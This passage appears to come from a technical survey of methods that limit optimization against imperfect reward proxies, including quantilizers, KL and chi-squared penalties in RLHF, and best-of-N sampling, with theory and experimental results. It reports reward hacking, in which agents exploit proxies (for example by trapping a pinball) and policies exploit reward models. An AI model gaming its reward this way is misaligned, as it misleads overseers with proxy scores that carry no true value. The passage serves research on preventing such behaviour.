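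| Goal tiles | Q-learning (a standard method) | Quantilizing agent | Fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the agent did about as well as a fair draw. With one goal tile, it did worse, and the theoretically best threshold of 0.8 gave the lowest result. The bound doesn't apply to this grid, where most tiles have a low reward. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that picks a tile at random and stays on it.

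### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that an optimizer could exploit:

| Task | Proxy | True objective | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

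Carey played the Mountain Car episodes by hand and split the Hopper episodes with a student volunteer. The pinball games came from a public dataset of human play. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey fixed the values of q in advance instead of deriving them from an estimate of the error. In describing the methods, Carey gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but the plotted results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

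The reinforcement learners that maximized the proxy all exploited it. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these learners on the true objective in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, while larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

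These results don't match the theory. The bound applied only to Video Pinball, because the hidden term there could only lower the true objective. One possible reason for the mismatch is the small amount of data. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 episodes in Hopper, but only 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. An imitating network can also produce behaviour that no demonstration contained, which the 1/q limit doesn't cover.

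### Language models

When the reference policy is a language model, a developer can sample as many options as the budget allows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses a rule that is nearly a quantilizer. The developer draws N responses to a prompt, ranks them with the reward model, and returns one at random from the top fraction q. With 1,000 responses and q = 0.1, the developer picks at random from the 100 highest-ranked. The resulting distribution differs from an exact quantilizer's by at most 1/N in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event.

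Sriraman and Block derive the rule differently, by maximizing the average proxy score minus a penalty on any probability above 1/q times the reference probability. When the penalty weight equals the largest possible reward, the solution is the quantilizer.

They measure success by *win rate*, the chance that a response is truly better than a random one from the reference policy, with ties counting half. By the reward model's own ranking, a response from the top fraction q beats everything below the cutoff and half of what lies above it, so its win rate is 1 − q/2. Suppose the reward model misranks a fraction ε of random pairs. The quantilizer makes each response at most 1/q times as likely, so the true win rate is at least

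1 − q/2 − ε/q

minus at most another 1/N for the finite number of samples. This is the formula from the running example. If the reward model misranks 1% of pairs, q = 0.14 guarantees a win rate of about 86%. The best value of the bound is above 50%, the win rate of an ordinary reference response, only if the model misranks fewer than one pair in eight.

Drawing more responses does not weaken this guarantee, because N and q are separate choices, whereas in best-of-N a larger N always means more optimization pressure. Sriraman and Block also prove that, if the developer sets q well, no rule based on sampling and scoring can improve on their rule's worst-case regret by more than a constant factor. Their work is theoretical, and they suggest that the rule may be too conservative in practice. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad a failure is, since a disastrous response counts as one loss,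 the same as a slightly dull one. Sriraman and Block show that a small misranking rate puts no useful limit on the loss in average true reward.

### Where the trusted distribution comes from

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, find quantilization appealing because it can make a whole class of actions safe without trusting any single one. But they ask where a trusted distribution would come from. The usual answer is human behaviour, and Carey's demonstrations are a small example. For most tasks, though, the designer would need a model that imitates people, and that model may put too much probability on actions that people almost never take. The guarantee then depends on the average harm from the model's actions, which can be much higher than the average harm from people's.

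The designer can partly test for this problem by sampling from the model and examining the results. The model also has to produce enough variety. If it predicts with near certainty what one person would do next, the quantilizer has almost nothing to choose from.

Demski and Garrabrant also worry about agents that modify themselves or build other agents. They argue that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI's partial answer is that a quantilizer will rarely hand a task to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under the reference distribution. That protection weakens if people routinely hand such tasks to optimizing software, because the reference distribution will then contain many such actions.

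### Setting q

Demski and Garrabrant also ask how a designer could estimate the average error k or decide how much risk to accept. In their version, the designer chooses r, the largest average overestimate they will accept, and sets q = k/r. With k = 0.01 and r = 0.05, q is 0.2 and the running example's guarantee is 0.85, almost the best possible.

In the example, a moderate mistake about k does little harm, but a large one does much more. If the designer sets q = 0.14 but the average error is really 0.02, the guarantee is 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the best q. If the error is really 0.1, the guarantee falls to 0.22, compared with 0.55 for the best q.

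A designer who adjusts q by trial and error faces a different danger. Demski and Garrabrant describe how such adjustments can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose the top option is overrated by 10 and all the others are scored correctly. The last column of the running example's table then gives the actual true values. Narrowing the draw from the top 500 to the top 100 raises the true value from 0.73 to 0.85. Narrowing it further to the top 10 lowers the true value to about zero, while the average proxy score keeps rising.

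In principle, q can be derived from a bound on the proxy's error. Suppose the proxy gives a probability distribution over each option's true value instead of a single score. The designer can use labelled examples from the reference distribution to bound the proxy's average log loss, which is high when the proxy gives the true values low probability. If a constant is added to keep the loss from going negative, a q-quantilizer can raise its average by a factor of at most 1/q. The designer then considers every true objective consistent with this limit and picks the policy with the best worst case. Better data tighten the limit and permit a smaller q. The chosen policy isn't always a quantilizer, because it can also exclude the top-ranked options if their true values are too uncertain.

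A bound that holds when errors are rare and large is hard to obtain. In the running example, a designer would need about 3,000 random draws for a 95% chance of seeing the one overrated option at least once.

### Quantilizing one step at a time

The factor of 1/q applies to a single draw, and the factors multiply over a sequence of draws. A policy that quantilizes six decisions separately with q = 0.1 can therefore make some sequences a million times as likely as they are under the reference policy. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

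Suppose two independent decisions each have options with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Drawing separately from the top eighth for each decision gives an average total score of 1.875, but makes some pairs of choices 64 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Drawing once from the top eighth of all pairs, ranked by total score, gives an average total of 1.67 and makes no pair more than 8 times as likely.

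Quantilizing each decision separately is safe if costs add up across decisions and no decision affects later ones, because the expected total cost then grows by a factor of at most 1/q. It can be dangerous when the cost depends on the combination of decisions. For example, six drugs may each be commonly prescribed and harmless alone, but deadly together. If doctors prescribe that combination once in a million cases, six separate 0.1-quantilizers, each choosing one drug, could prescribe it every time.

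Quantilizing the whole plan avoids this, but the benefit shrinks as plans get longer. With 100 independent decisions of the same kind, the top 10% of complete plans score an average of only about 0.55 per decision, because good and bad choices mostly average out within each plan. Drawing each decision separately from its own top 10% would give an average of 0.95. For long tasks, the designer has to accept either a small improvement over the reference policy or a very weak guarantee.

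### Harm from ordinary options

A q-quantilizer limits expected harm only to 1/q times that of the reference distribution. If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster once in 10,000 draws, a 0.01-quantilizer may cause one in 100. The rule therefore best suits tasks that people can do safely and sometimes do well. If one in ten attempts succeeds, q = 0.1 is enough. If only one in a million would succeed, q has to be about one in a million, and the bound then allows a million times the ordinary harm.

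According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose every action has a large side effect that the proxy omits, and that good and bad side effects cancel out under the reference distribution. The quantilizer might select only the actions with bad side effects. Its expected cost is still at most 1/q times the reference cost, but the reference cost is already very large because it counts only the harm.

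### When another rule has the better guarantee

A bound on the average absolute error rules out large overestimates and underestimates that cancel each other out. Carey considers the weaker assumption that overestimates minus underestimates average at most k under the reference distribution. The best rule then depends on how large individual errors can be.

If the proxy never underrates an option, the quantilizer's guarantee is the same as before. If it can underrate an option by up to u, the guarantee falls to

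G(q) − k/q − u(1 − q)/q

because underestimates on some options can now offset larger overestimates on others. In the running example, u = 0.05 raises the best q from 0.14 to 0.35 and lowers the guarantee from 0.86 to 0.70.

If errors in both directions can be arbitrarily large, every policy other than the reference policy has an unlimited worst-case loss, so a designer who wants a guarantee can only imitate the reference policy.

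Quantilization also loses its advantage if the proxy can underrate options by any amount but overrates none by more than a known amount v. Full maximization then guarantees the top proxy score minus v, and imitation guarantees the average proxy score minus k. Carey's proof implies that no other policy can guarantee more than the better of these two. In the running example, imitation guarantees 0.49. Maximization guarantees 0.70 if v = 0.3, so the designer should maximize, but only 0.40 if v = 0.6, which makes imitation better.

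A designer who can bound the mean squared error instead of the average absolute error also needs a different rule. The worst case in that setting depends on the coverage coefficient rather than the largest ratio, which leads to a chi-squared penalty.

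## Penalizing distance from a reference policy in RLHF

A quantilizer caps how many times as likely any option can become. Developers of language models usually use a penalty instead. They tune the policy π to maximize

(average proxy score under π) − β × (divergence of π from the reference policy ρ)

where β is a coefficient they choose. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF typically uses the KL divergence. The reward model usually scores the finished response, while the penalty accrues at each token, as β times the difference between the log probabilities that the two policies give that token.

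The optimizer can run to completion because β, the weight on the KL penalty, determines where it ends up. At the optimum, a small increase in divergence would raise the average proxy score by only β times that increase. A very large β keeps the policy close to the reference, and as β approaches zero, the policy approaches one that only maximizes the proxy score.

### The two solutions

With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the proxy score s(x):

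π*(x) = ρ(x) e^(s(x)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ ρ(x) e^(s(x)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms, which gives s(x) = β ln(π*(x)/ρ(x)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective shows that any policy π achieves

β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of π from π*)

The divergence is zero for π* itself and positive for every other policy, so π* is the best.

For the chi-squared penalty, it is convenient to use (β/2)χ². In terms of the ratio w(x) = π(x)/ρ(x), the objective is

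Σ ρ(x) [w(x) s(x) − (β/2)(w(x) − 1)²]

Increasing w(x) slightly changes the expression in brackets at the rate s(x) − β(w(x) − 1). At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every option with positive probability, since otherwise moving some probability from one option to another would help. So s(x) − βw(x) equals some constant t for all these options, and

w(x) = max(0, (s(x) − t)/β)

The cutoff t is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Options that score below t get no probability, and above t the ratio rises linearly with the score.

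If the proxy overrates one response by u, the KL solution multiplies that response's probability relative to every other response by e^(u/β). The chi-squared solution adds at most u/β to the ratio of the response's probability to its probability under the reference policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows that under the KL penalty, the resulting loss of true reward depends on the error through the exponential e^(u/β).

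Suppose 90% of the reference policy's responses score 0, 9% score 1, 0.9% score 2 and 0.1% score 10. The table gives the probability of a response with score 10 under each penalty:

| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.35% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.59% |
| 1 | 95% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 9.8% |

The KL and chi-squared penalties have different scales, so comparing them at the same β isn't fair. With β = 1, the chi-squared policy has an average proxy score of 0.33 and produces the extreme response 1.1% of the time. A KL penalty with β = 3.4 reaches the same average score and produces the extreme response 1.8% of the time, so a well-chosen KL coefficient is only moderately worse here. But a developer who sets the KL coefficient to 1 instead of 4 gets a policy that almost always gives the extreme response.

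### Heavy-tailed error

The extreme score in this example is at most 10. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when there is no such limit. They write the proxy as the true value plus an error, and they call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like. The construction is simple:

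1. Pick a very high threshold t, which the reference policy exceeds with some tiny probability Q.
2. Raise the probability of exceeding t to a larger but still small number p, and scale down the probability of all other responses to match.
3. The average proxy score rises by roughly p × t or more.
4. The KL divergence is only about p × ln(p/Q).

Suppose a score under the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, so the average score is 1.5. With t = 1,000,000, the reference policy exceeds the threshold once in 10¹⁸ responses, and the new policy does so once in 1,000 (p = 0.001). The average score rises to about 1,500, but the KL divergence is only 0.034. If the tail were exponential instead, with Q = e^(−t), the same change would raise the average score by about 1,000 and produce a KL divergence of about 1,000.

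In general, setting p = c/t adds at least about c to the average score, with a KL divergence of at most about (c/t) ln(1/Q). With a heavy tail, ln(1/Q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

The new policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy 99.9% of the time. If its enormous scores come from error, it gains nothing of value. Kwa and colleagues prove that when true value is light-tailed, the policy's average true value must return to the reference level or below as the KL divergence approaches zero. They call a huge proxy score with no true gain *catastrophic Goodhart*. They also show that a language model can implement such a policy by changing its token probabilities, because the score depends only on the finished text.

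The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the proxy score and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, possibly along with true value. They are more worried about developers who cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hold it near a target. A policy that sometimes exploits the reward model can then raise its score by making the exploits more extreme, and stay within the KL limit by giving up quality elsewhere.

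With a chi-squared penalty, the policy in the example would beat the reference policy only if β were below about three in a billion, because its chi-squared divergence is about p²/Q, or a trillion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a cap on the chi-squared divergence also caps the gain in proxy score. Their bound does not guarantee that true value rises. They also tuned a small language model on rewards they made heavy-tailed by raising the reward model's scores to powers as high as 10 while keeping their sign. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model did not rise steadily with the proxy score, but the two rose together more consistently with penalties that weigh large ratios more heavily.

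### Light-tailed error

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, a weaker KL penalty does increase true value. The KL solution multiplies each reference probability by

e^((true value + error)/β) = e^(true value/β) × e^(error/β)

Because the two factors are independent under the reference policy, the distribution of true value changes exactly as it would if the proxy had no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that when true value has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero.

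For example, suppose true value and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2. The KL solution then has an average proxy score of 5/β and an average true value of 1/β. With β = 0.5, the proxy score is 10 and the true value is 2. The proxy overstates the improvement fivefold, but stopping earlier would only reduce true value.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. They give an example in which true value is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact except on mediocre responses (those with true values between −1 and 1), where it has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so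 selecting for higher scores never raises the average true value above about 1.

This kind of dependence could explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true reward eventually falls as optimization continues, even though reward models seem to have light tails. Responses that exploit the reward model may tend to be bad.

A quantilizer has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues also consider drawing only from responses that score above a threshold, which is quantilization with a q that shrinks as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value returns to its reference level as the threshold rises, because the highest-scoring responses are then the ones with the largest errors.

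### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on generated text were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were less clearly normal, with a somewhat heavier tail, but random text is a poor stand-in for what a language model writes.

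Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an algorithm designed to find adversarial inputs. The best sequence scored only about 2.2, and its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, and its average score would be less than 0.03 higher. A quantilizer with the same divergence could draw from the top one in 630,000 of the chat model's responses.

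These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. Rewards that don't come from a learned model could be different. Kwa and colleagues mention financial returns, which are known to be heavy-tailed.

### Why a chi-squared penalty gives a guarantee

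Even with bounded scores, a KL penalty can be too weak for the kind of guarantee that pessimism gives in offline reinforcement learning. The reason is easiest to see when the proxy has a known mean squared error ε under the reference distribution. Let C(π) be a policy's coverage coefficient, and let L(π) be its average proxy score minus (β/2)C(π). Since C = 1 + χ², maximizing L is the same as using the chi-squared penalty. Let p be the policy that maximizes L, and c any policy chosen for comparison. As before, the regret V(c) − V(p) is the sum of V(c) − L(c), L(c) − L(p) and L(p) − V(p), and the second of these cannot be positive. By the coverage inequality, the first is at most √(C(c)ε) + βC(c)/2, and the third is at most

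√(C(p)ε) − βC(p)/2

This expression never exceeds ε/(2β), however large C(p) is, because the penalty grows faster than the possible error. The regret is therefore at most

√(C(c)ε) + βC(c)/2 + ε/(2β)

A large β makes the policy too cautious, which increases the middle term, and a small β allows overoptimization, which increases the last term. The best choice is β = √(ε/C(c)), which gives a regret of at most 2√(C(c)ε). With ε = 0.0001 and a comparison policy whose coverage coefficient is 10, this bound is 0.063. It does not depend on the coverage of the chosen policy, just as the bound for lower confidence bounds did not depend on its margin.

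This last step does not work with a KL penalty, because the penalty may be far smaller than the possible error. In the heavy-tailed example, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.034 had a coverage coefficient of a trillion.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues apply this argument to an algorithm that learns directly from preferences. They start from *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In the KL solution, each response's score equals β ln w plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so DPO uses β ln w as the score and adjusts the policy until these scores fit the annotators' choices.

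Their *chi-squared preference optimization* (χPO) replaces ln w with w + ln w and clips the differences between scores. The added w corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, and ln w to the usual KL penalty. The algorithm keeps the KL part because a pure chi-squared solution gives zero probability to every response below the cutoff, which makes their scores impossible to recover from the policy.

With n labelled pairs and a suitable β, the regret of χPO against any comparison policy c is at most of order

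√(C(c) × ln(number of candidate policies/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The omitted factor grows exponentially with the range of true rewards, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the logistic model of preferences. The result also assumes that this model is correct, that the scores implied by the candidate policies are bounded, and that the candidates include the best policy under the combined penalty. The ideal β depends on C(c), which the developer doesn't know. A β chosen without it gives a bound proportional to C(c) instead of its square root.

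Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of one solution is not enough for any algorithm if preferences need not come from a single score. For example, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### An example where KL fails

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and otherwise a useless response worth 0. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, and the developer has to learn which from n labelled pairs. With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that the data contain neither. Suppose this happens and the reward model picks the wrong one. The table gives the resulting true value, using a pure chi-squared penalty for simplicity:

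| β | KL: chance of the wrong rare response | KL: true value | Chi-squared: chance of the wrong rare response | Chi-squared: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 0.438 | 0.2% | 0.499 |
| 0.15 | 2.6% | 0.470 | 0.3% | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.433 | 0.3% | 0.498 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.022 | 0.6% | 0.497 |

Always giving the safe response would be worth 0.5. A large KL coefficient leaves too much probability on the useless response, and a small one puts too much on the wrong rare response. The chi-squared penalty does well over the whole range. The best KL coefficient still gives an acceptable result in this example, but every coefficient fails in a more elaborate construction in the paper.

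Huang and colleagues also trained a language model with about a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline, and the table gives the percentage it preferred, averaged over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
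| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the noise. χPO is much less sensitive to a poor choice of β or to extra training, although four passes with β = 0.05 reduced its win rate too. A developer can also apply chi-squared regularization when sampling responses, without retraining the model.

### Correlated proxies

A developer may not know the proxy's mean squared error, especially if the proxy and the true reward use different units, such as vehicle speed and commuting time. Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the two have a correlation r above zero over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy under that policy. They prove that

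true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where both gains are relative to the reference policy and in standard deviations. Multiplying the bracket by σ gives the objective they recommend, which is the average proxy reward minus σ√(1 − r²) × √χ².

We can derive the bound by first rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The difference between the proxy and r times the true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of this difference under another policy is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

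In the running example of 1,000 options, the proxy has a standard deviation of 0.289. Drawing from the top 100 raises the proxy's average by 0.45, or 1.56 standard deviations, with a chi-squared divergence of 9. If r is 0.9, true reward rises by at least 0.28 standard deviations when drawing from the top 100 and at least 0.48 when drawing from the top 500. If r is 0.8, the bound for the top 100 is negative, while the top 500 still guarantees a gain of 0.33.

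For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive, so it cannot guarantee any improvement. One reason is that part of the proxy's variation can come from starting states that the policy does not choose, such as the prompts in RLHF. Even then, the objective protects against doing worse than the reference policy, because keeping that policy guarantees a change of zero. Liu and colleagues train directly against the worst true reward that the same correlation allows.

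### Penalizing what the policy visits

The divergence in this bound compares how often two policies visit each state-action pair, while the usual penalty in RLHF compares their action probabilities in each state. In a long task, small changes in those probabilities can add up to a large change in which states the policy visits.

Suppose the reference policy leaves a good state with probability 1% at each step and can never return. A policy that leaves with probability 2% has a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.004 at each step in that state. But if rewards are discounted by 1% per step, it spends about a third less discounted time there. Using a similar construction, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for a broad family of divergences between action probabilities, no penalty of any size can guarantee that a higher penalized score means a higher true reward.

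The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, because the prompt is the only state and the policy does not affect it. The two KL divergences are also equal if each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the equivalence to fail for language models that use tools or hold longer conversations.

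The frequency of visits is harder to penalize than action probabilities because there is usually no formula for it. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the visits of the two policies, and use its output to estimate the ratio. They tested the method in the traffic simulator and four other settings. In the glucose task, the policy gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In the RLHF task, a larger reward model stands in for the true objective. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty:

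| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, state-action visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
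| Chi-squared, state-action visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

In the glucose task, whether the penalty applied to visits or actions mattered much more than which divergence it used. Policies with an action penalty gave slightly too little insulin at each step, and the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty did slightly better than KL, but the difference was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The table shows what each penalty can achieve when well tuned, but a designer who can't measure true reward would have trouble finding the best coefficient. Chi-squared penalties and penalties on visits also tended to work over a wider range of coefficients.

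### When a KL penalty is enough

If proxy scores lie between 0 and R, the KL solution never makes an option more than e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With R = 1 and β = 0.5, the largest possible ratio is 7.4, so an average absolute error of 0.01 under the reference policy can grow to at most 0.074 under the KL solution. For bounded rewards, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related limit on the true reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of the true objective with the same KL penalty. The loss is at most the root mean squared error times a constant that depends on β.

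The ratio can be much smaller than this limit when many reference responses score close to the best. In the running example, β = 0.1 allows a ratio of up to 22,026, but the top option becomes only about 10 times as likely because hundreds of other options also have high scores. The average proxy score is 0.90 and the average error is at most 0.1, so the true value is at least 0.80, compared with the 0.86 that the best quantilizer guarantees. The KL penalty is riskiest when a few rare responses score far above everything else, as in the example with a score of 10.

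Developers can bound the reward by clipping it. This prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can create a new error if large rewards are accurate. For example, clipping a trading system's rewards would penalize a large loss and a ruinous one equally.

Another option is to keep the KL penalty but mark down uncertain scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, consider reward models that give a distribution over the reward r of each response. Their pessimistic rule replaces the score with

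−β ln(average of e^(−r/β))

If a response is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, its score is about −9.3 with β = 1 and about −0.5 with β = 100, so the rule becomes more cautious as the KL penalty weakens. The rule helps only if the reward model's distribution reflects its actual errors.

Real training also doesn't reach the KL solution. In experiments on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, achieved only a fraction of the proxy gain possible at the same KL divergence. Two policies with equal KL divergence can therefore differ greatly in proxy gain. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards policies where small parameter changes have little effect on the reward. The reward model tended to be more accurate for these policies, and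 the method outperformed a KL penalty in several language-model experiments.

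## Choosing how many samples to draw in best-of-N

A developer can also optimize against a reward model without any training. In *best-of-N*, the developer draws N responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. A larger N makes the batch more likely to contain an excellent response, but also more likely to contain a bad one that the reward model overrates. N is the method's only setting, so it is both the search budget and the only limit on optimization pressure.

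Best-of-N can return a response only if it is in the batch, and the chance of that is at most N times the response's probability under the reference policy. The largest ratio π(x)/ρ(x) is therefore at most N, and the coverage coefficient is too. The KL divergence grows much more slowly with N. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound of ln N − 1 + 1/N, which is 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

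In the running example of 1,000 options with an average absolute error of 0.01, the worst case is again that the whole error falls on the top option:

| N | Average proxy score | Largest average overestimate | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 6.3 | −5.3 |

The best choice is N = 9, with a guarantee of 0.81, compared with 0.86 for the best quantilizer. Best-of-9 makes the top option about nine times as likely as under the reference distribution, yet 13% of the time it returns an option that scores 0.8 or less. A quantilizer that made the top option likelier by the same factor would draw only from the top ninth.

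### How regret depends on N

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues study a developer who knows the proxy's mean squared error ε under the reference policy. Rewards lie between 0 and R, and c is a comparison policy with coverage coefficient C. Let ℓ = ln(R/√ε). Ignoring constant factors, the regret of best-of-N against c is at most

CRℓ/N + √(Nε)

once N exceeds a multiple of Cℓ.

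The error term, √(Nε), follows from the coverage inequality, because the coverage coefficient of best-of-N is at most N. The search term, CRℓ/N, covers the risk that the batch contains nothing as good as what c would produce. Its derivation imitates c by drawing responses from the reference policy and accepting each with probability c(x)/(Mρ(x)), capped at 1. The accepted responses follow c, except that responses more than M times as likely under c as under ρ come up too rarely. These make up at most C/M of c's output, because the average of c(x)/ρ(x) under c is C. About one draw in M is accepted, so N = Mℓ draws almost always include an accepted response. The imitation therefore misses at most about Cℓ/N of c's output, and each miss lowers the score by at most R. Best-of-N does at least as well by proxy score, because it picks the highest-scoring response in the same batch.

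The two terms are equal when

N = (CRℓ/√ε)^(2/3)

and each is then (CRℓε)^(1/3). Suppose C is 10, R is 1 and the root mean squared error is 0.01, so that ε is 0.0001 and ℓ is 4.6:

| N | Search term | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 277 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

The best N is thus about 280, ignoring constants, and the regret is on the scale of 0.17. (The sum of the terms is slightly lower at N = 440, but the rate is the same.) The best possible method has a regret on the scale of √(Cε), or about 0.03. The ratio between the two grows as reward models improve. If the root mean squared error falls to 0.001, the best method's regret scale falls tenfold, but best-of-N's falls only about fourfold.

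Better tuning of N cannot close this gap, because Huang and colleagues prove that for any N there is a problem with a small coverage coefficient on which the regret is at least of order ε^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

Best-of-N does better if the comparison policy never makes any response more than W times as likely as the reference policy does. Then N can be about Wℓ, and the regret is of order √(Wεℓ), which is close to the best possible when W is close to C. With W = 10, N is 46 and the regret scale is 0.07. Questions with right and wrong answers have this property. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, a policy that draws only from the reference policy's correct answers makes each of them ten times as likely, so C and W are both 10.

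### Accepting or rejecting samples

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, *InferenceTimePessimism*, that separates the search budget from the optimization pressure. A coefficient β sets the pressure, and N only limits the number of draws. The algorithm samples from the chi-squared solution of the previous section, in which a response with score s is max(0, (s − t)/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. It works as follows:

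1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the cutoff t at which the weights max(0, (s − t)/β) average 1 over the batch.
3. Draw a new batch and go through it in order, accepting each response with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (R − t)/β.
4. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one more draw from the reference policy.

Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. The cutoff is then 0.8 and the largest weight is 10. The algorithm always accepts a response that scores 1, has a 50% chance of accepting one that scores 0.9, and rejects everything below 0.8. Returned responses score 0.93 on average.

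The algorithm accepts one draw in ten on average, so the chance that it rejects 100 draws in a row is about one in 38,000. Raising N from 100 to 10,000 therefore barely changes its output, whereas best-of-N would keep choosing draws closer to the top of the ranking.

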